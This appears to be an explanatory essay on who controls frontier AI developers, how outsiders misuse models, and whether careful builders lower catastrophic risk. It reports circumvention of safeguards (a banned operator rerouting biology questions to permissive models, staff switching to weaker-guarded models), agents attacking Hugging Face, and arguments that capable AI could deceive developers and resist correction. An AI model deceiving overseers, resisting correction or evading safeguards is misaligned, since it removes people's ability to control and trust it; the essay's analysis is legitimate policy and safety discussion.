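Anthropic divides control between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single share, and any four of them can decide how to use it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Four founders acting together could therefore control the company's shareholder votes, though no founder could do so alone. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that issuing new stock cannot dilute this share. If a majority of the founders cannot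 agree, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

The trust's power is more indirect. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board but has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The trust's directors are a majority only when its seats are filled. In early October 2026, one of its four seats was vacant, which left three directors on each side, and Amodei could break a tie. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described these rules as they stood before the company went public, and noted that the agreement governing the trust was not public. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that two of the trust's directors make up the board's safety and risk committee, while Amodei's sister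 Daniela, the company's president, sits on the committee that nominates directors.

OpenAI's formal checks are stronger. Its foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The foundation can also halt a model's release, according to the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that monitors the company's restructuring. The campaign's *Sept 2026 update* (2026) says the company must consider only its mission, not profit, in safety and security decisions.

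But the two boards consist largely of the same people. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical assessment, only two of the foundation's 11 directors are not also on the company's board. One is Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. The other is Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. The foundation appointed him in September 2026, and he attends the company's board meetings without a vote. If Sam Altman and the company's board made a dangerous decision together, most of the people entitled to overrule it would have helped make it.

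OpenAI's history also shows that a board's formal right to fire the chief executive may not be enough to remove him. In November 2023 its board fired Altman, saying he had lost its confidence. Pressure from Microsoft, other investors and staff who held valuable shares brought him back five days later, and two of the three directors who had fired him resigned. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, Anthropic's general counsel told worried investors that the same thing could not happen there, which is reassuring only as long as the chief executive deserves to stay.

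Musk has far more control over SpaceX than any single person has over Anthropic or OpenAI. Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* reports that almost nobody could remove him without his consent. Shareholders who together own less than 3% of the stock cannot bring certain lawsuits, and the rest must settle disputes through arbitration. Mint's *Elon Musk’s control over SpaceX expands with super voting shares* adds that the company did not plan to have a majority of independent directors. Mark Zuckerberg has similar but weaker control over Meta, with about 61% of the vote.

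Musk said in 2025 that he wanted enough control over Tesla, his car company, to guide it, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy". Dow (2026) reports in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* that the boards of the two companies set up committees in October 2026 to explore a merger, which would dilute every shareholder's holding except Musk's.

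Dividing control protects better against one person's ambition, and the founders' share and the trust divide control of Anthropic to some extent. However, all these arrangements depend on directors finding out in time. Directors can't vote against a secret project if they rely on the managers running it to tell them about it.

### What else stands in the way?

A large staff is probably the best protection today. Training a frontier model takes many specialists, and some of them would notice a suspicious order. They can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. Jan Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI, left in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But employees do not always oppose their leader. After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave unless he returned. The protection will shrink if AI takes over more of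 the research, because fewer people will see what the company is doing.

Rivals also protect the public, because a company whose competitors have equally capable systems cannot easily overpower everyone else, and those systems might help expose it. Most of the race models leave out this benefit of having several developers. Merging all frontier work into one project would end the race, but it would give whoever ran the project the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear.

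Courts can punish misconduct and force companies to disclose documents. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers for allegedly building models they knew could cause catastrophic harm. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure on the condition that its foundation control the company. But a lawsuit takes months or years, and a judge depends on other people to enforce the ruling, so someone who had already replaced those people with obedient machines could ignore it.

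Governments are much stronger than any company for now. They have police and armies, and can cut off a data centre's power. They can also act quickly, as the American government did when it ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release. But a government's strength is no protection if the government is the one seizing power. A company might then restrain it by refusing to help. Anthropic, for example, has refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. The worst case is a head of government and a developer working together, because they would control the police, the army and the AI.

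### Who counts as a bad actor?

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also shows how hard it is to agree on who the dangerous party is. Some observers may see a company protecting the public from a government that wants too much power, while others may see unelected executives overruling an elected government. China's reaction to Amodei's call for pacing reflected a similar dispute between countries. Such disputes support the objection that "bad actor" is a political label people apply to their opponents, and that a policy built on it will mostly protect whoever gets to apply it.

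Some critics apply the label to the companies that give the warnings. In Goodman's *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru accuses them of "a ploy for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour. She says existing laws should hold them liable. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports a milder criticism from experts and former government evaluators, who thought the two companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

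Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the companies did not invent the danger. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or more. He adds that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that the leaders mean what they say about the risk, but much weaker evidence that anyone should trust them with great power, because a person can sincerely fear a technology and also want to be the one who controls it.

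Many limits on power don't require anyone to know what a leader intends. A bank can require two signatures for a large payment without suspecting its manager of theft. James Madison made the general point in 1788, when he defended the separation of powers in the American constitution: "If men were angels, no government would be necessary." If xAI had required a second person to approve every change to Grok's instructions, the rule could have stopped the employee who changed them in February 2025 while trying to help, as well as someone who meant harm.

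Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train their models to refuse to help anyone seize power, including the developer's own executives, and audit them for secret loyalties. Developers would also share their strongest systems with several parties, so that no small group had sole use of them. They also propose that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one company could not control all of those systems through a loyalty hidden in its AI. Each measure has a drawback. Sharing a powerful model more widely, for instance, gives more people the chance to steal or misuse it.

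Such limits also cannot avoid every political judgement. Somebody has to decide who may use a restricted model and who will oversee those who check compliance, so regulation may itself concentrate power. The hardest case is a constitutional crisis in which two people both claim to be the lawful president. An AI system trained to obey only lawful orders would have to favour one of them or refuse both, and the people who wrote its rules might have unknowingly made that choice years earlier.

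## What could outsiders do with a model they did not build?

Checks inside a company restrain only the people who work there, but most people who might misuse a frontier model will never train one. They can instead pay to use a model, download it, steal it or copy its abilities. The developer keeps significant control only over those who pay.

### How a model's abilities spread

A developer can refuse a customer's requests or close the account, but determined customers can regain access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that secretly supplied Claude models to life scientists in countries Anthropic does not serve. Anthropic closed the accounts behind the platform in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days and then changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models.

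A thief can steal either access to a model or the model itself, in the form of its weights. One criminal group used a company's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A developer can stop this by cancelling the key, but no one can revoke stolen weights. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA on a public forum, and they spread across the internet. Meta had announced the model about a week earlier and shared it only with approved researchers. A state that stole a stronger model would probably keep it secret, so the theft would add one dangerous actor instead of thousands.

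Distillation trains one model on a stronger model's answers, which copies the stronger model's abilities without needing its weights. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic objects to competitors doing it covertly through fake accounts. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to people affiliated with Alibaba, and over 23 million to Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models.

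A model copied through distillation does not inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges hardly mention those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. It also reports that staff at Z.ai tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because of its safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in this account because it competes with the companies it accuses and wants tighter limits on their chips.

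Outsiders don't need fake accounts to use an open-weight model, and the only safeguards left are those trained into it. Beam, an open-weight model from the American company Reflection AI, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, according to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). These refusals and redirections may stop a casual user, but they would not stop someone who can retrain the model.

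### How long does a leader's safeguard last?

Once open-weight models match the leading models in an ability, safeguards on the leading models no longer keep that ability from people who can run an open-weight one. Estimates of how long open-weight models take to catch up depend on the ability measured.

| What researchers compared | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
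| Separate hacking tasks, mid-2026 | 4 months | AISI |
| Long simulated attacks on a company network, mid-2026 | Almost 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking ability overall, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that open models were generally about three months behind the leaders in October 2025, so they have not been steadily catching up. They may have been catching up in hacking, where the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Open models seem to have more trouble matching closed ones on long tasks. Carey's *Mozilla Report* describes a 2026 report by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which found that open models match closed ones on coding. On a demanding test of agents, however, the best open model scored 68%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83%.

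If every closed developer blocked a dangerous use and no open developer did, the block would protect the public for roughly four to seven months. If only one leading company blocked it, the protection could be much shorter, because users could switch to a rival's model the same day, as Z.ai's staff did. Open models could also take longer to catch up. AISI warns that its figures do not predict how soon they will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

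An attacker may not need the best model if a cheaper one lets them afford many attempts. One of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 to run with Anthropic's models, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

A short lag is dangerous only if the ability that spreads is dangerous. Most uses of open models are harmless, and delaying the spread of better translation or coding by a few months protects nobody. The lag matters most once a leading model can help someone cause mass death.

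### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) considers what would have happened if physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. Governments could not have deterred everyone, and cities might not have survived. Bostrom argues that humanity has been lucky in its discoveries so far, because the most destructive weapons happen to need rare materials and large organisations.

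Bostrom hypothesises that, at some level of technology, the devastation of civilisation becomes almost certain unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. The danger comes from three features of the present world. States cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law in secret, no authority can reliably solve the most serious global problems, and people have very varied motives. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

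Suppose one person in ten million wants to use a destructive technology to cause harm. If only 10,000 specialists can use it, the chance that any of them wants to cause harm is about 0.1%. If 100 million people can use it, about ten of them will want to cause harm, and there will almost certainly be at least one. The risk grows because more people have the ability, even though the motive is no more common. This differs from the unilateralist's curse, in which the actors mean well and make mistakes.

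The calculation assumes that people with this aim are as capable as everyone else. They may be less capable, because planning mass murder for years takes patience and cooperation that very disturbed people often lack. Bostrom claimed only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. His main remedy for this kind of danger is policing good enough to catch almost anyone preparing an attack. This could require constant surveillance, which would give whoever ran it the kind of power that someone planning a coup would want.

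### What Aum Shinrikyo lacked

Aum Shinrikyo shows that a wealthy group with this aim can exist and still fail. By 1995 the cult had around 10,000 followers in Japan, more in Russia, and probably hundreds of millions of dollars. Some followers had graduate training in chemistry and biology. Danzig and colleagues (2011), who interviewed former members for *Aum Shinrikyo*, found that the cult's chemists managed to kill people with nerve gas, but its biologists failed completely. In 1993 the cult sprayed anthrax over a Tokyo neighbourhood, but it used a veterinary vaccine strain, and nobody is known to have fallen ill.

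The cult had money and motive, but it lacked people who could recognise and correct mistakes, and it could not easily ask outside experts for help. This is the limit AI could relax most directly, because a capable model can explain a failure at any hour, without the risk that an outside expert would become suspicious or tell the police. AI could also let a smaller group do the work, leaving fewer people who could reveal the plan. If the group ran an open-weight model on its own computers, no company would see its questions.

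AI helps much less with other limits. A group still needs materials, equipment and somewhere to work unnoticed, and its members still have to do the physical work. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the virologist Michael Imperiale stresses how hard it is to turn theory into practice. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, disagree that inexperience offers much protection. They argue that basic laboratory skills would be enough for the simplest kinds of misuse.

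### Does AI help beginners with dangerous biology?

The largest public experiment on this question found little benefit from AI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that represent the steps of making a virus, using a harmless substitute. They randomly assigned participants to use the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

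Too few people finished for the trial to rule out a real benefit. Participants with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks and usually got further before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) changes what the trial implies about newer models. It reanalyses the conversations and notebooks from one task in which only 12 people in the AI group succeeded. The original paper reported that 56 people had requested the right materials, which suggested that most of them failed for lack of practical skill. But many had also requested wrong materials, and only 29 eventually used the right materials and method, of whom 41% succeeded. Bad advice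 from the AI therefore caused part of the failure, and models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. However, the 29 may have been the more able participants, so better advice would not necessarily have raised the others' success rate to 41%.

AI helps beginners much more with work they can do on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet on eight sets of biology problems. Those with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* puts accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it. Those rounded figures imply a ratio of only 3.4, and beginners with AI still got most answers wrong. They did not get the best out of the models, which often scored higher on their own.

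Much of this knowledge is already in models that anyone can download. Reflection AI tested 13 open-weight models on 100 questions about practical laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. The models scored between 48% and 61%, while the median expert biologist scored below 31% on questions chosen to match their field. High scores are weak evidence of danger, because the models in the laboratory trial did well on written tests but still gave bad advice. However, the scores suggest that filters on closed models can no longer keep this kind of knowledge from a determined person.

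Reflection AI concluded that releasing Beam would have a limited effect on the risk of biological weapons. Its tests compared Beam with 12 existing open models. If every developer considers only how much risk its own release adds, each may correctly find that it adds little, even as the best open model becomes much more capable over a few years.

Beginners may also be the wrong people to study. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology could benefit more, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Aum Shinrikyo's biologists had at least that much training. A laboratory trial of such people using current models would reveal more about the danger than another trial of beginners using 2025 models.

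Nobody can convert these results directly into a chance of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what it would mean if a repeat of the trial found that AI made beginners five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak, but the original chance is very uncertain.

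### What criminals and states have done so far

Reports from developers show what people try to do with models outside of experiments. The table lists some of the operations that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Who | What they used Claude for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to Russian intelligence | Phishing, break-ins and theft, with more than 20 organisations targeted | Succeeded; they took over 300,000 identity records from one government body |
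| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group | Break-ins and extortion | Succeeded; one company lost more than a terabyte of data |
| A Chinese app studio | Running 4,700 fake personas on dating apps | Reached at least 25,000 people in two weeks |
| A group in northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | A test launch apparently failed |
| A freelance team in Russia | Software for drones that could choose and attack targets | Tested on real circuit boards; no reported attack |
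| Scientists in five biology cases | Research useful for medicine or for weapons | No reported harm, and no claim that they intended any |

The harm actually done was theft, spying and deception. As far as Anthropic knows, the attempts to make weapons had not produced a working one, and none of the cases came close to a catastrophe. In the biology cases, it is unclear whether anyone attempted harm. One researcher studied how bird flu adapts to mammals, which could help doctors recognise a dangerous strain early or help someone create one. Anthropic's filters limited that researcher to the company's weakest models, which provided mostly clerical help.

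OpenAI's reports describe less dramatic uses. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that criminals were adding AI to their existing methods instead of building new ones around it. The cases in its February 2026 report included romance scams, fake legal services and covert political campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026). By September, Anthropic had found that AI carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations it described, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. The Russian group's agents automatically rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it.

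The change may be real, but the two companies have different customers, and Anthropic chose its most notable cases. Such reports also have no comparison group, so they cannot show how much the same people would have achieved without AI. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* compared participants who attempted three complete attacks with models from 2025 to participants who attempted them without AI. AI mostly made no statistically significant difference, but it raised the share of beginners who succeeded at the easiest attack by 18 percentage points. Models have since become much better at hacking, so this result probably understates what they can do now.

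The largest gap in the evidence concerns open-weight models. Anthropic and OpenAI can report misuse because they can see it, but no one keeps a record when someone runs a downloaded model privately, so no one knows how much these models are misused.

### The case for openness

Defenders sometimes need a model that its developer cannot switch off or restrict. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face asked a closed model for help. The model refused because closed models generally decline questions about hacking, a safeguard the attacking agents ran without. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that Hugging Face said it could detect the intrusion only by using a Chinese open-weight model.

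This is a strong argument for giving capable models to defenders, but a weaker one for giving them to everybody. A closed developer could approve security teams in advance and lift the restrictions for them. The scheme would have to work within hours and include small organisations that nobody expected to be attacked. It would also let a few companies decide who counts as a defender.

Open models also make power less concentrated. A government or company that controlled the only capable systems could deny them to its opponents, but it can't take back weights they have already downloaded. Outsiders can also study an open model's internal workings, which helps them find hidden loyalties. AISI uses open models for some of its safety research.

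Outsiders who run an open model on their own computers can also keep their data private. According to Anthropic's misuse report, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, exposing company secrets and working passwords. Customers who ran either company's open model themselves would have avoided this.

In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei said he would not support a ban on open-weight models, although he fears that attackers will benefit more than defenders. He wants governments to test every model above a certain level of ability before release, whether open or closed. Open and closed models would still need different standards, because a developer can fix a closed model after release if the tests missed something.

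### When can defence keep up?

Defenders have the best chance when they can use a new ability before it spreads, but the lag helps only if they use it to fix flaws. If the best closed model finds a flaw in a web browser, the browser's maker can fix it and send the fix to most users within weeks, well within a lag of four to seven months.

Publishing a security fix can help attackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The model did not have to discover the flaws, because the fixes revealed where they were. Software makers can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, but hospitals with old equipment and factories that cannot easily stop their machines will remain exposed for much longer.

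Biological defence is slower. In January 2020 scientists designed a vaccine against Covid-19 within days of learning the virus's genetic sequence, but almost eleven months passed before a Western regulator authorised one, and most of the world waited longer. A head start of a few months would not have been enough. AI may speed up vaccine design further, but trials, manufacturing and distribution took most of the time.

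The more promising biological defences don't require knowing which pathogen is coming or which AI model an attacker used. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check their customers and orders, and governments can stockpile protective masks and improve the ventilation of public buildings. Some of these measures take years to put in place, so governments would have to start well before a leading model becomes dangerous.

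## Does it help if careful people build it first?

Masks, vaccines and the screening of DNA orders can protect people from someone who misuses a model, but they offer much less protection from a model that its own developer cannot control. Several of today's leading developers started out in response to that danger, reasoning that if somebody is going to build very powerful AI anyway, it should be somebody careful. Whether they were right depends on how much a developer can reduce the danger by being careful.

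### The case that the builder matters

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that how dangerous AI is depends largely on its developers and the societies that govern it. He rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. The chance that someone misuses a model depends on the developer's safeguards and tests. The chance of losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well the developer's researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer holds it back when something looks wrong. Amodei thinks good choices can make these risks very small, though never zero.

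He needs more than this to justify building such systems himself, since a company that builds nothing causes no accidents. He adds that a sizable number of organisations can build powerful AI, so it will arrive whether or not Anthropic takes part. A careful company's systems could also help people defend themselves against AI that others build carelessly. He thinks halting development is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might take the lead and because he expects great benefits, especially in medicine. However, he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

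### The case that it does not

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied alignment for more than two decades. In an online supplement to the book, *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, they write that it makes no difference whether "good guys" or "bad guys" win the race, because an AI doesn't pick up its preferences from whoever is closest to it.

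MIRI's *The Problem* argues that a model's goals are likely to be rough stand-ins for what its developers wanted. Engineers run an algorithm that adjusts the model until it behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals themselves, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. Evolution, for example, favoured people who had many descendants, but it gave them a taste for sugar and fat rather than a wish for descendants. That taste led people to nourishing food until they invented junk food.

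A very capable system with the wrong goals would have reasons to resist correction. Whatever its goals were, it would be more likely to achieve them if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off or change those goals. Its developers could not learn from mistakes in the usual way, because the first serious one might kill everybody. MIRI's leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

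Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI with nuclear power. The operators at Chernobyl neglected safety manuals based on well-understood physics, so more careful operators could have prevented the explosion. AI developers have no comparable manual, so even a more careful developer would not know what to do.

MIRI expects that safer ways to build AI exist in principle, but regards them as a distant hope. A developer's character still matters under MIRI's argument, because good intentions could lead the developer not to build superintelligence, even though they would not make it safe.

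### How hard is alignment?

Both positions fit on a scale from Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which describes three scenarios for how hard it is to make advanced AI safe and what the company could contribute in each.

| Scenario | How hard safety is | What a careful developer can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods are already largely sufficient | Little against catastrophic accidents, which are unlikely anyway |
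| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it | Safe methods, which it finds and spreads |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system much more capable than people | Evidence of the danger, and a warning to the world |

The builder's care matters most in the intermediate scenario, where Amodei's argument belongs. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to the pessimistic end. Anthropic wrote that in a "near-pessimistic" case it might work on safety research and on halting AI progress in the meantime, which is roughly what MIRI recommends. The two sides therefore largely agree about what to do if alignment is out of reach, but disagree about whether it is and whether developers would find out in time.

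That second disagreement makes Amodei's promise to stop hard to rely on. Anthropic itself warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. MIRI compares testing such a system to choosing a ruler by watching how the candidate plays a board game. A candidate who knows people are watching will play nicely, whatever he or she intends to do later.

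Developers' choices affect today's models, whose rates of cheating in Gray Swan's tests ranged from under 1% to over 60%. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now works on alignment at Anthropic, is encouraged by how gradually models have improved. He argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as the models improve. The attack on Hugging Face fits this view, since it did limited damage and OpenAI changed its procedures afterwards.

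Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such lessons may not carry over, because some problems appear only once a system is capable enough to deceive its developers or escape from them. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, they point out that early submarines often sank or exploded, and that engineers learned from these failures. People cannot learn to build superintelligence this way if the first failure kills everyone.

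The disagreement is therefore about how closely the last failure people survive will resemble the first one they could not survive. If each model is only slightly more capable than the one before, the two failures should be similar, and Leike's approach could work. But if AI systems rapidly improve their successors, developers may skip the stages they could have learned from. This risk is one of Amodei's own reasons for wanting to slow down now.

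The two sides also disagree about what goals training produces. Amodei has argued that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from, so people should not expect them to pursue one narrow aim ruthlessly. Yudkowsky answers that the number of aims makes no difference, because a superintelligence with a hundred aims would compete with people for resources just as one with a single aim would. This is a good answer on the number of aims, but humanlike motives might include some concern for people. Neither the varied behaviour of today's models nor an argument about resources can show whether such concern would survive in a far more capable system.

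Developers hope that AI will help with the hardest research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has argued that making future systems safer will require more powerful AI, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI capable of solving alignment would also be able to deceive the people who asked it to, who could not tell a correct solution from a flawed one. The objection is strongest for theories about systems that do not exist yet. If an AI proposes a fix for a fault in a present model, researchers can try it and measure the result.

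Some of Anthropic's own researchers are closer to the pessimists than Amodei's essay might suggest. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he thought the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Hubinger's estimate is still far below MIRI's and leaves plenty of room for a careful developer to make a difference.

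### Is alignment a matter of good management?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls Amodei's position the "operational excellence" theory of alignment, which holds that a highly competent and moderately cautious developer can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees that incompetence can make the risks much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that the same will be true of far more capable systems. He adds that Amodei has to believe this, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy.

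That last remark proves little, because having a motive for believing something does not make it false. The complaint about missing argument is more serious. Training carefully, looking inside models and holding back suspicious ones are sensible precautions, but listing them does not show that they would be enough for a superintelligence. The safest airlines rely on engineers already knowing how to build their aircraft, and good management cannot supply that knowledge.

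Amodei relies on research as well as management. In September, he asked for time to do research that he thinks has only recently become possible. He considers the 2023 calls for a pause premature because models were then so simple that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and act on their own, so researchers can learn from them both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. If he is right, a careful developer is useful mainly because it will spend the extra time on this research. His estimate that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet.

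Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the companies manage themselves as well as outsiders assume. They point to banks that still require short passwords full of symbols, although long, memorable ones are harder for a computer to guess. The person who wrote the official guidelines behind the old rule apologised for it in 2017. An organisation may not listen to the experts it employs, especially on questions that hardly affect its profits.

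### The race to the top

Anthropic hopes to make its rivals more careful, so its strategy does not depend only on its own system being first. Amodei uses "race to the top" to mean competition that raises safety standards across the industry, and he says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. Anthropic publishes safety methods that rivals can adopt and risk analyses that help the public oversee the industry. It also tries to show that a company can behave responsibly and still succeed commercially.

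Recruitment also puts pressure on other companies. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

This probably works to some degree, but it is hard to tell how well. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's, while Meta took 17 months. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that rivals with similar frameworks may have been responding to pressure from regulators. The account of recruitment is Amodei's own, and Mowshowitz suspects that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much they care about its practices. Companies can also copy each other in backing away from commitments,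 and by mid-2026 four of the leading developers had weakened their promises to pause.

A practice should spread most easily this way if job candidates and customers can see it and rivals can adopt it with little sacrifice. A published framework meets both conditions, but delaying a model by a year does not. The race to the top may therefore do least to encourage the practices most needed in a dangerous race.

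A leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, but by staying ahead it also speeds up the whole field, as Amodei admits. Some safety methods speed up the field directly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made models better behaved and much easier to sell. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that people debated whether this "really" was safety research, and maintained that it was. The company also argued that it had to work on the largest models because some dangers might appear only in them, which commits it to keeping up whenever a rival builds a larger one.

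Mowshowitz thinks that by competing for superintelligence, Anthropic encourages its rivals to hurry towards it too, as well as to improve their standards. He thinks this is a poor exchange because even Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate. He also notes that Amodei admits a company can influence the others from second place, though less strongly.

### Companies founded on distrust

Several of today's competitors were founded because people believed the wrong developers were in the lead. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, the year after Google bought DeepMind. In the spring of 2015, Altman had written to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

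In 2021 a group of OpenAI's staff founded Anthropic, which its co-founder Kaplan (2023) called an AI safety and research company in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*. Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice-president of research, has since said that people building such a technology need to be able to trust their leaders' motives. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and came to distrust the company. In 2023 he founded xAI, arguing that a truth-seeking AI would be safer than what OpenAI and Google were making.

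All three new companies joined the race they worried about, and their founders' confidence was a poor predictor of how careful they would be. Anthropic has the best grade in the AI Safety Index, while xAI has an F. In July 2025, after xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, the chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Yudkowsky and Soares cite this as proof that nobody can engineer exact desires into an AI. It is weaker evidence that a careful company would have failed too, because better testing might have caught the problem before the public saw it.

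Anthropic's effect on the speed of the race is harder to judge. Members of its founding team had already done a great deal to accelerate AI at OpenAI, where they showed that models improve predictably as they get larger and then led the work on GPT-3, one of the first modern large language models. At Anthropic, they trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and set off a commercial rush that Anthropic had declined to start but soon joined.

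### When does a careful newcomer reduce the risk?

A simple calculation with invented numbers can show what such a newcomer has to achieve. Suppose a careless developer will build the first superintelligence, with a 30% chance of catastrophe. A careful developer, whose system would carry a 10% risk, then enters the race with a 50% chance of winning. The average risk falls from 30% to 20%.

But the two rivals will probably hurry more than the careless developer would have alone. If the faster race multiplies both risks by 1.5, the average is back to 30%, and the newcomer has not reduced the risk. With any larger multiplier, the newcomer has made the world more dangerous, even though it is three times as safe as its rival.

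Call the careless developer's risk c, the careful one's s, and the chance that the careful one wins p. The newcomer's advantage disappears when the race multiplies both risks by

c/((1 − p)c + ps)

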